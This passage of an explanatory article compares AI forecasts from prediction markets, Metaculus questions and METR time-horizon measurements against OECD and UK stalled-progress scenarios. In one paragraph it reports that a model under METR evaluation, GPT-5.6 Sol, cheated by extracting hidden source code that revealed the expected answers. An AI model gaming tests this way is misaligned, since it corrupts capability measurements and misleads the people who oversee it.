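# Prediction markets, expert surveys and stalled-progress scenarios for AI compared

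## What a forecast claims and what a scenario claims

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of when AI systems will reach a defined level of ability (a milestone) and how likely they are to reach it at all. Some come from prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. A price of 30 cents for a contract that pays one dollar implies roughly a 30% chance. Forecasting platforms gather probabilities from volunteers and score them once the outcome is known. Researchers also survey many people who build or study AI, asking them all the same questions.

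Governments and institutes also publish scenarios, which each describe one way the future could go. In some, AI progress stalls, meaning that the best systems stop improving, even if existing ones keep spreading to more users. The OECD has published one such scenario. These scenarios normally come without a probability, so when a market or survey points to rapid progress, it is hard to tell whether the scenario contradicts the forecast or the forecasters have already allowed for it.

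### Probability spread over dates

A full forecast for a milestone spreads probability over all the possible dates, and a forecaster who names only a single year leaves out most of what they believe. For example, a hypothetical forecast might give a 10% chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2027, 25% by the end of 2029, 50% by 2033, 75% by 2045 and 88% by 2100. These probabilities are cumulative, meaning that each is the chance that the milestone has arrived by that date, so they can only rise or stay level over time.

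The median is the date at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, here 2033. This forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to arrive by then, which is different from expecting it in 2033. The quartiles are the dates at which the cumulative probability reaches 25% and 75%, here 2029 and 2045, so half of the probability lies between them. The lower quartile is four years before the median and the upper quartile is twelve years after it. This asymmetry is natural when the earliest possible date is close and there is no latest possible date.

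That leaves 12%, which covers every future in which the milestone comes after 2100 or never comes. Headlines are most likely to omit this part. Two forecasters can both give a median of 2033 but disagree a great deal about how AI might go, because one puts 5% on "after 2100 or never" and the other puts 40% there. A forecast that puts any probability on "never" has no average date. If that probability is more than 25%, the forecast also has no upper quartile, and if it is more than 50%, it has no median.

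The 12% is still not the probability of a stall. A ten-year stall moves probability to later dates without adding any to "never", while steady but very slow progress could fail to reach the milestone by 2100 without any stall. A stall that begins after the milestone does not affect the forecast. Estimating the probability of a stall therefore requires a separate question.

A checkable forecast also needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether and when the event happened. Surveys define artificial general intelligence (AGI) in different ways, so their median dates for "AGI" may refer to different events. Even with good criteria, a single outcome seldom settles whether a forecaster was right, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen 30% of the time. Over many forecasts, one can check whether the forecaster is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the events they put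 at 70% happen. Most published figures combine many people's answers, and the method of combining them can change the result.

### One path, with no probability

A scenario describes what might follow from a chosen set of starting assumptions. The claim is that things could go this way, which is enough for planning but not for placing a bet. A ministry can ask whether its budget would survive a stall in AI progress without first deciding that a stall is likely.

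Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true. Suppose the chance of a stall within five years is 20%. Specifying that a shortage of electric power causes the stall might lower the probability to 10%, and specifying that the stall begins in 2028 might lower it further, to 2% or 3%. Any scenario detailed enough to be worth reading has a probability near zero as written, but that is not a reason to dismiss it. It is more useful to estimate the probability of the wider class of futures that the scenario represents. This requires a definition precise enough to check, such as "the top score on a named index of AI ability does not rise for 24 months". A set of four scenarios also doesn't imply a 25% chance for each, because a report may include them for contrast.

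Readers often treat scenarios as forecasts. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is a scenario of very fast progress. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, counts it among "influential AI forecasts" and compares its task lengths with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. This is a fair check on whether the world is following that path, since the scenario contains dates and numbers. But a mismatch is only weak evidence that the scenario's writers had their probabilities wrong.

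### Forecasts that hold only on a condition

A conditional forecast holds only if some stated assumption is true, and an unconditional forecast covers every case. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that progress stalls before 2030. If there is no stall, she puts the chance of some milestone by the end of 2030 at 60%. If there is one, she puts it at 10%, because the milestone might arrive just before the stall sets in. Her unconditional forecast weights the two cases by their probabilities:

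0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%

The 50% figure already accounts for the possibility that progress stalls. A reader who lowers it by another fifth to allow for a stall gets 40% and has counted the stall twice. A reader who starts from the 60% figure, which leaves out a stall, does need to adjust for one, and the correct adjustment gives 50%.

A common condition in AI forecasts is that governments and companies do not deliberately slow AI down. A forecaster who assumes this has ruled out laws and voluntary pauses that would do so, but still has to allow for a technical or economic stall. Forecasts that extend a trend line have a condition that is easier to miss, which is that the trend will continue. In AI, the trend line that people extend most often comes from a chart of task lengths.

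### The time horizon, step by step

METR, a research nonprofit, introduced the measure behind that chart in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). The paper uses 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with an automatic check for success. One of the shortest, a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script, takes a person 3 seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies about 30-fold takes eight hours.

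Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, did most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the length of each task. AI agents (a language model plus software that lets it use tools) then attempted the same tasks about eight times each. Agents fail more often at tasks that take people longer, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a falling S-shaped curve, the logistic, to each agent's record:

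p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time that a task takes a human, p is the agent's chance of success at it, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because when t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 0.8, and Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours succeeds 80% of the time at two-hour tasks and 20% of the time at fifty-hour ones.

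The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date. Horizons rose from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for its o3 in 2025, doubling roughly every 207 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision with 228 tasks, found a shorter doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. After a further METR update in November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, citing the news site The Information.

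Kwa and colleagues also extrapolated the 2019–2025 trend and calculated that AI systems would reach a horizon of one month (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. This forecast is conditional on the trend continuing, and they themselves called the extrapolation naive. The three-year range doesn't account for a stall or a speed-up. If the horizon reached one 40-hour week in late 2026 and then doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach one month around the middle of 2027, a year before the early end of their range.

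### What the time horizon does not measure

The hours in a time horizon measure how long people take to do the tasks, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A ten-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a system can run for ten hours. A 50% horizon also does not mean that a system has an even chance at every task of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

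The measure also captures much less than a job involves. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and need no knowledge of a particular workplace, so the human times are those of a capable newcomer. When Kwa and colleagues tried real fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than its maintainers, and the agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. Agents also did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those in a changing environment, though they improved on these at a similar rate. Horizons can be very different outside software. METR (2026), a note by one of the measure's main authors, put those for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter. According to the same note, no 99% horizon exists because measuring one would take around 300 highly varied tasks in every band of task length, with almost no errors in any of them.

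Naam argues that the gap between benchmark and workplace performance is now enormous. By his calculation, the 80% horizons implied by benchmark scores are 33 times longer than those on real work inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than those inside Google. The exact multiples are uncertain because he had to convert scores on a different index into horizons, and because some of the tasks that staff give an agent may be impossible for anyone. But the direction of the gap fits what METR found on messy tasks. A forecaster who uses the benchmark horizon to measure how much office work AI can replace will probably predict the milestones too early.

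Precision matters as much as scope when judging whether progress has stalled. METR's first time horizon estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. The trend is more robust than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treating the human times as uncertain. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

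Equal steps on the chart may not represent equal gains in ability, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how hard each task is for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. They saw no reason to assume that difficulty rises more regularly among longer tasks. A future chart could therefore flatten or steepen because of the tasks, even if the pace of AI progress had not changed.

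The chart can also level off while models keep improving, because a model that already solves nearly every task in the test suite has little room to score higher. METR (2026) warned in March that its results were growing more sensitive to analysis choices for this reason, and correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. By May it was labelling all measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

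### Where a stall would start from

A stall that began in December 2026 would freeze AI at a high but very uneven level. Faisal reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish software tasks that take a person about a working week. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models. Models do worse at work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom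 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The six models that the research group Epoch AI tried on its own everyday work included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

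## What stalled progress means in published scenarios

In a stall, the best AI systems stop improving for longer than the usual gap between releases. A checkable stall scenario needs a start date, a duration and a measure of ability, for example "no system released in 2027 or 2028 does measurably better than the best system of December 2026".

In a slowed-progress scenario, the best systems keep improving, but clearly more slowly than before. Over short periods, this is easy to mistake for a stall. If the doubling time of METR's time horizon lengthened from under four months to two years, the horizon would still grow by about 40% in a year. But METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks alone often makes the horizon uncertain by a factor of two in both directions, so a year of such growth could look like no growth.

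Slow adoption concerns how many people use AI and for what. If a hospital takes ten years to install a 2026 system, the delay is not evidence of what the systems of 2036 can do. Use can also grow quickly during a stall. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues compare a stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Far more people fly today than in 1960.

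A deliberate slowdown can look the same on a chart as a stall caused by technical limits. For example, a law that capped the size of training runs could hold abilities flat for years. Hobbs and colleagues include both in one scenario, where progress can stall because of technical limits, a fall in investment or policy that halts development on purpose. Comparing this scenario with a forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown requires excluding the policy route first.

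### Two hard cases

Scores can stop rising because a test has become too easy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a very hard set of mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Its successor can gain at most two points on the first and none on the second, however good it is, so flat scores on these tests wouldn't be evidence of a stall. Giving both models a harder test can show whether the new one is better. METR's November update had the same purpose, since only 5 of the 228 tasks in its old suite took people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. But if new models kept scoring 60% on a test where people score 95%, there would still be room for higher scores, and a stall would be a serious possibility.

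In the other hard case, no new system can do anything its predecessors couldn't, but the price of running the best one falls tenfold. This counts as a stall if "ability" means what a system can do at any price. A price drop of this size is realistic. Hobbs and colleagues cite a 280-fold drop between 2022 and 2024 in the cost of running a model that matches OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on a test of language understanding.

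However, a lower price can increase what a system achieves on a fixed budget. A user can now make ten attempts for the old price of one. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success and a program can check the answers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. Extra attempts don't help with tasks that the system always fails, and GPT-5 always failed about a third of METR's tasks near its own horizon. A forecast question about a stall should therefore either name a budget or state that price doesn't count.

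### The OECD's stall

The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, released the study by Hobbs and colleagues in February 2026 as a working paper, which doesn't represent the organisation's official view. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence available up to October 2025 and interviewed nine experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They wrote four scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

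The paper calls all four scenarios plausible but gives none of them a probability, and its interview questions didn't ask experts for one. The abilities that the experts expected AI to have by 2030 fit the "slows" and "continues" scenarios. Some experts also thought a halt was plausible, and some thought it plausible that AI would surpass people at most or all tasks. They had little confidence in their own predictions. This is weak evidence about how likely a stall is, because an expert who calls something plausible might give it a 2% or a 30% chance.

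In the stall scenario, progress levels off soon after 2025, and the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025. Companies keep building applications and more people use them. The systems handle short, well-defined tasks with a lot of human support. They still make things up, and they lose coherence on longer tasks.

Hobbs and colleagues also score each scenario on the OECD's nine capability indicators: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition (monitoring one's own reasoning) and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; physical manipulation; and robotic intelligence. Each has five levels, and level 5 is roughly human. The best systems of late 2024 were at level 2 or 3 on every indicator, and in the stall scenario the best systems of 2030 are still at the same levels. But the levels are so wide that unchanged scores would be weak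 evidence of a stall. Even in "slows", where the systems of 2030 are markedly more capable, five of the nine indicators rise by less than a full level.

The scenario has two variants. In "AI as a Narrow Tool", systems get better at tasks such as coding and mathematics, but the gains don't carry over to other work, and problem solving rises from level 2 to level 3. In "Simple AI Agents", systems get better at keeping track of their own work, so metacognition rises from 2 to 3. They can then do simple computer tasks on their own, and harder ones in fields with plenty of training data, such as software engineering. The best systems improve in both variants, so by the strict definition both count as slow and uneven progress rather than stalls. A forecaster who counts them as stalls will give stalled progress a higher probability than one who doesn't.

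### The arithmetic of the four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues extrapolated time horizons for seven kinds of task in each scenario. For software, they started from GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months.

| Scenario | Rule for task length | Software horizon in mid-2030 | Indicators compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Doubles once, then stays flat | 4 hours | All nine unchanged |
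| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Four up one level, five up by less |
| Continues | Each doubling takes seven months | 24 days | Seven up one level, two up two |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over 1 month | All up two or three levels |

Hobbs and colleagues count a day as 24 hours of human work and a month as 43,830 minutes, so the 24 days under "continues" in this table are 576 hours, or more than three months of full-time work. The 2 days under "slows" are 48 hours, which is more than a 40-hour week.

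The three growth rules are versions of one formula. If each doubling takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take

T = 7 × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) months

where r is 1.3 for "slows", 1 for "continues" and 0.9 for "accelerates". Under "slows", the first four doublings take 7, 9.1, 11.8 and 15.4 months. The horizon keeps growing without limit, which is what separates this scenario from a stall. Under "accelerates", they take 7, 6.3, 5.7 and 5.1 months, and even infinitely many doublings add up to only 70 months. Taken literally, the formula makes the horizon infinite around the middle of 2031. Hobbs and colleagues don't extrapolate beyond one month, and they call the 10% relatively arbitrary. By their calculation, the "accelerates" scenario would come about in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster than the last, and in 2034 if each were only 3% faster.

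The stall scenario assumes a ceiling of twice the starting value, and past data can't supply a better number. METR explains on its time horizon page that the early part of a curve that levels off looks like exponential growth, so small differences in the data can lead to very different ceilings.

One passage in the paper mistakenly gives the starting value, GPT-5's horizon, as 217 minutes instead of 137, apparently because someone ran together the digits of 2 hours 17 minutes. From 137 minutes, the ceiling is 274 minutes, or 4.6 hours. The paper's table shows 4 hours because Hobbs and colleagues round down.

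### Slow Burn and Plateau

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, is more recent and has five scenarios. None includes a halt, but progress slows in two of them. In both, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. They differ in adoption, which is limited in "Slow Burn", where the economy gains little and job losses stay within certain sectors. In "Open Frontier", adoption is significant and many more people lose their jobs.

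Like the OECD team, the Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods, but it expects AI capabilities to keep increasing. It argues that capability could rise even in a significant slowdown, as companies find new ways to integrate AI and turn it into products. By that standard, almost nothing would count as a stall. Hobbs and colleagues include the same kind of refinement in their stall scenario but treat capabilities as unchanged, so the two bodies could disagree about whether the same developments by 2030 meant progress had stopped.

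The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, calls its low-progress scenario "Plateau". It is unclear from the name alone whether AI abilities stop improving or keep improving slowly.

### The stall's ceiling against measured horizons

The OECD's stalled-progress scenario can be tested because it specifies a measure and a date. Two months before the paper came out, METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, 4 hours 49 minutes, was already above the scenario's 4.6-hour ceiling, but only by 15 minutes. When METR reran the same tasks on different evaluation software, the estimate was 4 hours 30 minutes, four minutes below the ceiling.

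METR's larger January suite also raised the starting value, GPT-5's horizon, from 138 to 214 minutes. The comparable ceiling is therefore 428 minutes (7.1 hours), twice the new starting value. Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes on the same suite, so its results don't show that the ceiling was too low.

Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, is better evidence. After METR's March correction, the model's estimated horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, whose lower end is below the ceiling. When METR left out the tasks whose text was publicly available, the estimate dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, three minutes above the ceiling. The drop came almost entirely from a handful of machine-learning research tasks, at which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. METR also worried that it had overestimated the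 length of the longest tasks, so it capped every task at eight hours. This lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%, and some remained above eight hours.

In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Even the lower end of that interval is above 7.1 hours, which settles the question for software.

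GPT-5's horizon is uncertain too. Its interval in January ran from 117 to 480 minutes, and a true value of 480 would put the ceiling at 16 hours. However, these intervals mostly reflect which tasks are in the suite, and both models were tested on largely the same ones. If the suite greatly understated GPT-5's horizon, it probably understated Mythos Preview's too, so GPT-5 is unlikely to have been at the top of its interval while Mythos Preview was at the bottom.

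### How fast the horizon grew

The scenarios without a ceiling have to be tested by the speed of progress. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, about eight months after OpenAI released GPT-5. The table shows how many months the rise from GPT-5 to Mythos Preview would have taken under each OECD rule, with partial doublings counted proportionally.

| Rise in the 50% horizon | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Actual |
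|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 minutes to 16 hours | Never | 26 | 20 | 18 | 8 |
| 214 minutes to 16 hours | Never | 18 | 15 | 14 | 8 |
| 137 minutes to 8.5 hours | Never | 15 | 13 | 13 | 8 |
| 214 minutes to 8.5 hours | Never | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

The rows that start at 137 minutes use the OECD's own baseline but mix METR's old and new suites. The fairer comparison starts at 214 minutes. From there, the rise to 16 hours took little more than half the time it would take even under "accelerates". But if the true horizon of Mythos Preview was only 8.5 hours, the three growth rules all give about nine months, and this comparison doesn't distinguish between them. The Mythos Preview measurement is therefore much stronger evidence against the stall's ceiling than against slowed progress.

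Much of the mismatch comes from using the long-run doubling time of seven months. METR's January suite gave a doubling time of 131 days for recent models. At that rate, with no acceleration, the horizon would go from 214 minutes to 16 hours in a little over nine months. The "Continues" scenario would have come close to the measured path if Hobbs and colleagues had based it on the recent trend, but the 131-day figure came out three months after their evidence ended.

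Later measurements are higher but harder to use. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Metavert lists the resulting horizons as 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 hours if those runs are excluded and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR doesn't consider any of these robust, although even the lowest is above the 7.1-hour ceiling.

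The 40-hour horizon that Faisal reported for GPT-6 Astra in November comes from a newer suite with longer tasks, so the comparison with GPT-5 is rough. It is not far short of the roughly 48 hours that "slows" reaches at its end in mid-2030. Under the "slows" rule, the horizon would take 35 to 46 months to reach 40 hours, depending on which GPT-5 figure it starts from, but it actually took less than 16 months.

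### Where the ceiling may still hold

The stall scenario has ceilings for six other kinds of task, and some have held up better than others. In mathematics, the baseline is 119 minutes and the ceiling is just under four hours. GPT-6 Astra has almost certainly exceeded that ceiling. Its 98% score on FrontierMath Tier 4 doesn't convert directly into a time horizon, but OpenAI reports that the model has also helped solve long-standing open problems, which would take a mathematician far longer than four hours.

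For computer use, where a system works with a screen as a person would, the ceiling is 3.6 minutes. By METR's ratio, software horizons are 40 to 100 times as long as computer-use horizons. If that still held for Mythos Preview, its 16-hour software horizon would correspond to a computer-use horizon of 10 to 24 minutes. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, with the model taking roughly 40 minutes per task. A person might be faster or slower. The ceiling therefore seems to have been too low for some time, but neither figure is a measured horizon.

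For driving, Hobbs and colleagues give a baseline of 93 minutes without human intervention, a ceiling of about three hours and a doubling time of 20 months. Starting from mid-2025, driving would reach its ceiling in early 2027 if it stayed on trend. If it is still below the ceiling in December 2026, that would fit a stall and steady progress equally well. For simulated robot arms, the baseline is 1.8 minutes and the doubling time is six months, so the trend would have crossed the ceiling around the start of 2026. Results in software and mathematics are a poor guide to whether robot arms actually crossed it, because progress in physical tasks has been slower and the experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed expected this to continue.

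Hobbs and colleagues set no ceiling for work that depends on judgment, where models remain weaker. In METR's November tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. The combination of strong coding and mathematics with weak judgment somewhat resembles "AI as a Narrow Tool", except that systems in that variant can't link tasks together over long periods, as a week-long software task requires. "Simple AI Agents" fits the software results better, since it allows for harder work in fields with plenty of training data. It fits the mathematics less well, because its agents still struggle to produce new ideas for solving problems.

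### A stall that starts later

Hobbs and colleagues have a good answer to the failed ceiling. They describe their projections as illustrative and as one input among many. They also point out that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. A horizon of one working week in November 2026 fits that path. The measurements count against a stall in which software horizons level off soon after 2025 at about twice GPT-5's, but not against one that begins in 2027 or 2028.

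This defence works only if someone commits to a new start date and a new ceiling. If the start can always be postponed by another year, no measurement can count against the scenario. The simplest update is to apply the OECD's rule again and double the 40-hour horizon, which gives a ceiling of 80 hours, or two working weeks. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Faisal reports, the best systems would reach it around March 2027.

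## What prediction markets and forecasting platforms say now

Prediction markets and forecasting platforms publish probabilities, which the OECD's scenarios lack. However, their main AI questions are about when a milestone will arrive or whether a company will announce it, so they capture the chance of a stall only indirectly, through the probability that forecasters assign to late dates.

### Prices and distributions

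Polymarket uses real money. Anyone can pay $1 to create one Yes share and one No share in a question, and anyone who holds one of each can exchange the pair for $1. When the question resolves, the winning share normally pays $1 and the other pays nothing. A trader who thinks the event has a 70% chance expects to profit on average by buying Yes at 60 cents, and such purchases push the price up until no one thinks Yes is underpriced. Traders can also sell before the question resolves. Kalshi, a US exchange, works in much the same way, and Manifold uses play money.

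The percentage Polymarket displays is the midpoint between the prices at which traders can buy and sell a share. In November 2026, its question *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed a 66% chance of a value between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion. A Yes share cost 68.3 cents and a No share 37.3 cents, so buying both cost $1.056 for a pair that pays $1. A trader who put the chance at 64% would have expected to lose money on either share. Such gaps tend to be wider in markets with few traders, where one person can also move the price more easily. Total trading on this question was about $319,000. Drew reported in *When Will We Reach AGI* that bets on an OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million in a single week.

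Nobody buys anything on Metaculus. Forecasters submit a probability or, for a date, a whole distribution, and the site combines these into a community forecast. It scores people with a logarithmic rule. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p, her expected score on a yes-or-no question depends on

q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

This is highest when p equals q, so forecasters do best by reporting what they actually believe. But the reward can be very far off, since the main AGI question doesn't close until December 2199.

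### The current readings

That question dates from August 2020. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set four conditions that a single AI system must meet. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces the first two. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with a person and a machine and try to unmask the machine. It must also be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware. The blog Forecasting AI Futures lists the other two, which are test scores. The system must score 90% on average and at least 75% in every subject on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, and 90% at the first attempt on APPS, a set of programming problems.

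A second Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), has easier conditions. It includes a Turing test, school mathematics and a video game, but no robotics.

Real-money prediction markets instead take bets on OpenAI announcing that it has achieved AGI. The wallet app Solflare carries Kalshi's version, *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, and ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* tracks Polymarket's. The readings below date from April to mid-2026, before METR measured a 40-hour time horizon in November, so forecasters may have changed their estimates since.

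| Question | What settles it | Reading | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI (Metaculus) | Turing test, model car, exam and coding scores | Median November 2030; quartiles March 2028 and October 2036 | 1,900 |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Easier tests, no robotics | Median September 2027; quartiles September 2026 and November 2029 | 1,800 |
| AGI When? (Manifold) | High-quality adversarial Turing test | Average 2046 | 1,100 |
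| OpenAI announces AGI (Kalshi) | OpenAI's own announcement | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 | Not given |
| OpenAI announces AGI (Polymarket) | OpenAI's announcement, checked against several sources | 12% before 2027 | Not given |

The upper quartile of the first question limits how much probability its forecasters can be giving to a long stall. The 25% chance that the milestone arrives after October 2036 has to cover every cause of such a delay, including a stall that began before the milestone, slow but continuing progress, and robots taking a long time to master model kits. The probability on earlier dates could also include stalls of three or four years, which the forecast would not show separately.

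The forecasts leave more room for a stall after the first milestone, weakly general AI. On a separate question, 357 Metaculus forecasters gave a median of 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence, with a 25% chance that the gap will be 117 months (almost ten years) or longer.

Kalshi's three prices imply a nearly constant yearly chance of an OpenAI announcement. They give an 85% chance of no announcement by the end of 2026. In that case, the probability of one in 2027 is 11/85, or 13%. If there is still none by the end of 2027, the probability over the next two years is 18/74, or 24%, which is again about 13% a year. These prices don't suggest that traders expected either a stall or a sudden acceleration, at least in announcements.

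### Manifold's outlier

Manifold's *AGI When?* looks far more pessimistic than Metaculus, in large part because of how the site calculates its headline year. The figure is a probability-weighted average of the possible years, not the median, and the last answer, 2049, also covers all later years. In about April 2025 the headline was 2031, but one trader added up the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 and got 62%, which puts the median at 2029 or earlier.

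The average had reached 2038 by March 2026 and 2046 by May. That last average is only three years below the cap, and any answer up to 2029 is at least 20 years below it, so traders can have put at most 3/20, or 15%, on those years. Their view of AI probably didn't change that much while measured abilities were rising quickly. They may have come to doubt that anyone would run the test. Commenters on the question pointed out that nobody seemed to have scheduled one, and that companies train their models not to deceive people, which an AI has to do to pass. Because the market uses play money, traders also have little reason to correct a bad price on a distant year.

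### How the date has moved since 2020

In 2020 the median forecast for general AI was about 50 years away, according to Longterm Wiki. By early 2025 it had moved up to mid-2030, but by October 2025 it was later again, at October 2033. In 2026 it moved earlier, to April 2033 in late February, September 2032 in mid-March and November 2030 by mid-year.

The median was thus about the same in mid-2026 as in early 2025, even though the passage of time alone would have pushed it later. In early 2025, forecasters put 25% on arrival before the end of 2026. When dates pass without the milestone, their probability has to move to later ones. If the whole 25% had moved and nothing else had changed, the new median would be the old 62.5th percentile, somewhere between mid-2030 and March 2039. Good news about AI must have offset most of that delay. The quartiles also moved closer together, from about twelve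 years apart to eight and a half.

Forecasts for weakly general AI have a different history. In July 2023, The Decoder reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast made in early 2020. That date has passed. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* gives 2027 as the median in July 2025, and it was still 2027 a year later. The forecast date therefore moved back by more than a year and a half over three years, even though AI improved enormously in that time. Forecasters may have been too optimistic in 2023, or one of the tests may be harder to pass, or to get anyone to run, than it looked.

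### The slowest requirement sets the date

A question with four conditions resolves only when a system has met all four, so the timing depends on the last one. Forecasting AI Futures reported that in early 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o already scored 88.7% on the exam questions, against the required 90%, and described robotics as probably the limiting factor. It also raised the possibility that the coding dataset contains errors, which would keep even a perfect programmer below 90% if enough of the official answers were wrong.

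The main Metaculus date is therefore partly a forecast about robot dexterity. A system that could do every intellectual job might arrive years earlier without resolving the question. A stall in robotics alone would push the date back even if software kept improving, so a late date on this question is weak evidence that forecasters expect a general stall.

The Turing test could delay the resolution of both Metaculus questions. One commenter on Manifold cited an experiment in which GPT-4.5 was told to act human and people picked it as the real person 73% of the time. Another replied that those conversations lasted five minutes. An expert with two hours has many more chances to catch the machine, which could give itself away by being much better at mathematics than any human.

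### Who decides what counts

An announcement is easier to check than a Turing test, but it may not reflect what a system can do, because OpenAI could announce AGI as marketing or stay silent for contractual reasons. Forecasting AI Futures described a deal under which Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, with AGI defined as a system able to generate $100 billion in profits. In early 2025, traders on Polymarket and Kalshi put the chance of an announcement that year at 27% and 24%, respectively. OpenAI made no such announcement, so betting No was right even for a trader who expected rapid progress.

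Looser criteria lead to arguments. After traders had bet on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, its creator was still discussing with them what should count as AGI. One option was a long Turing test run by experts, and another was an AI that could replace a remote worker. Many traders had apparently bet No because they thought the creator wouldn't accept any Turing test as sufficient. Whichever definition the creator chose, some traders would have ended up with bets on a different question from the one they had in mind.

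Polymarket's AGI question relies on several sources, and ClearMarket notes that the rules don't cover what happens if they disagree. Polymarket settles the question through UMA, an outside system in which a proposed answer stands unless someone challenges it. A 12% price therefore also includes the chance of an unexpected ruling, which matters most when the event is unlikely.

### Why a long-dated price is not a probability

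Money in a prediction market can't earn interest elsewhere. If a contract pays $1 after T years with probability p, and a trader could safely earn a yearly rate r on other investments, the contract is worth

p / (1 + r)^T

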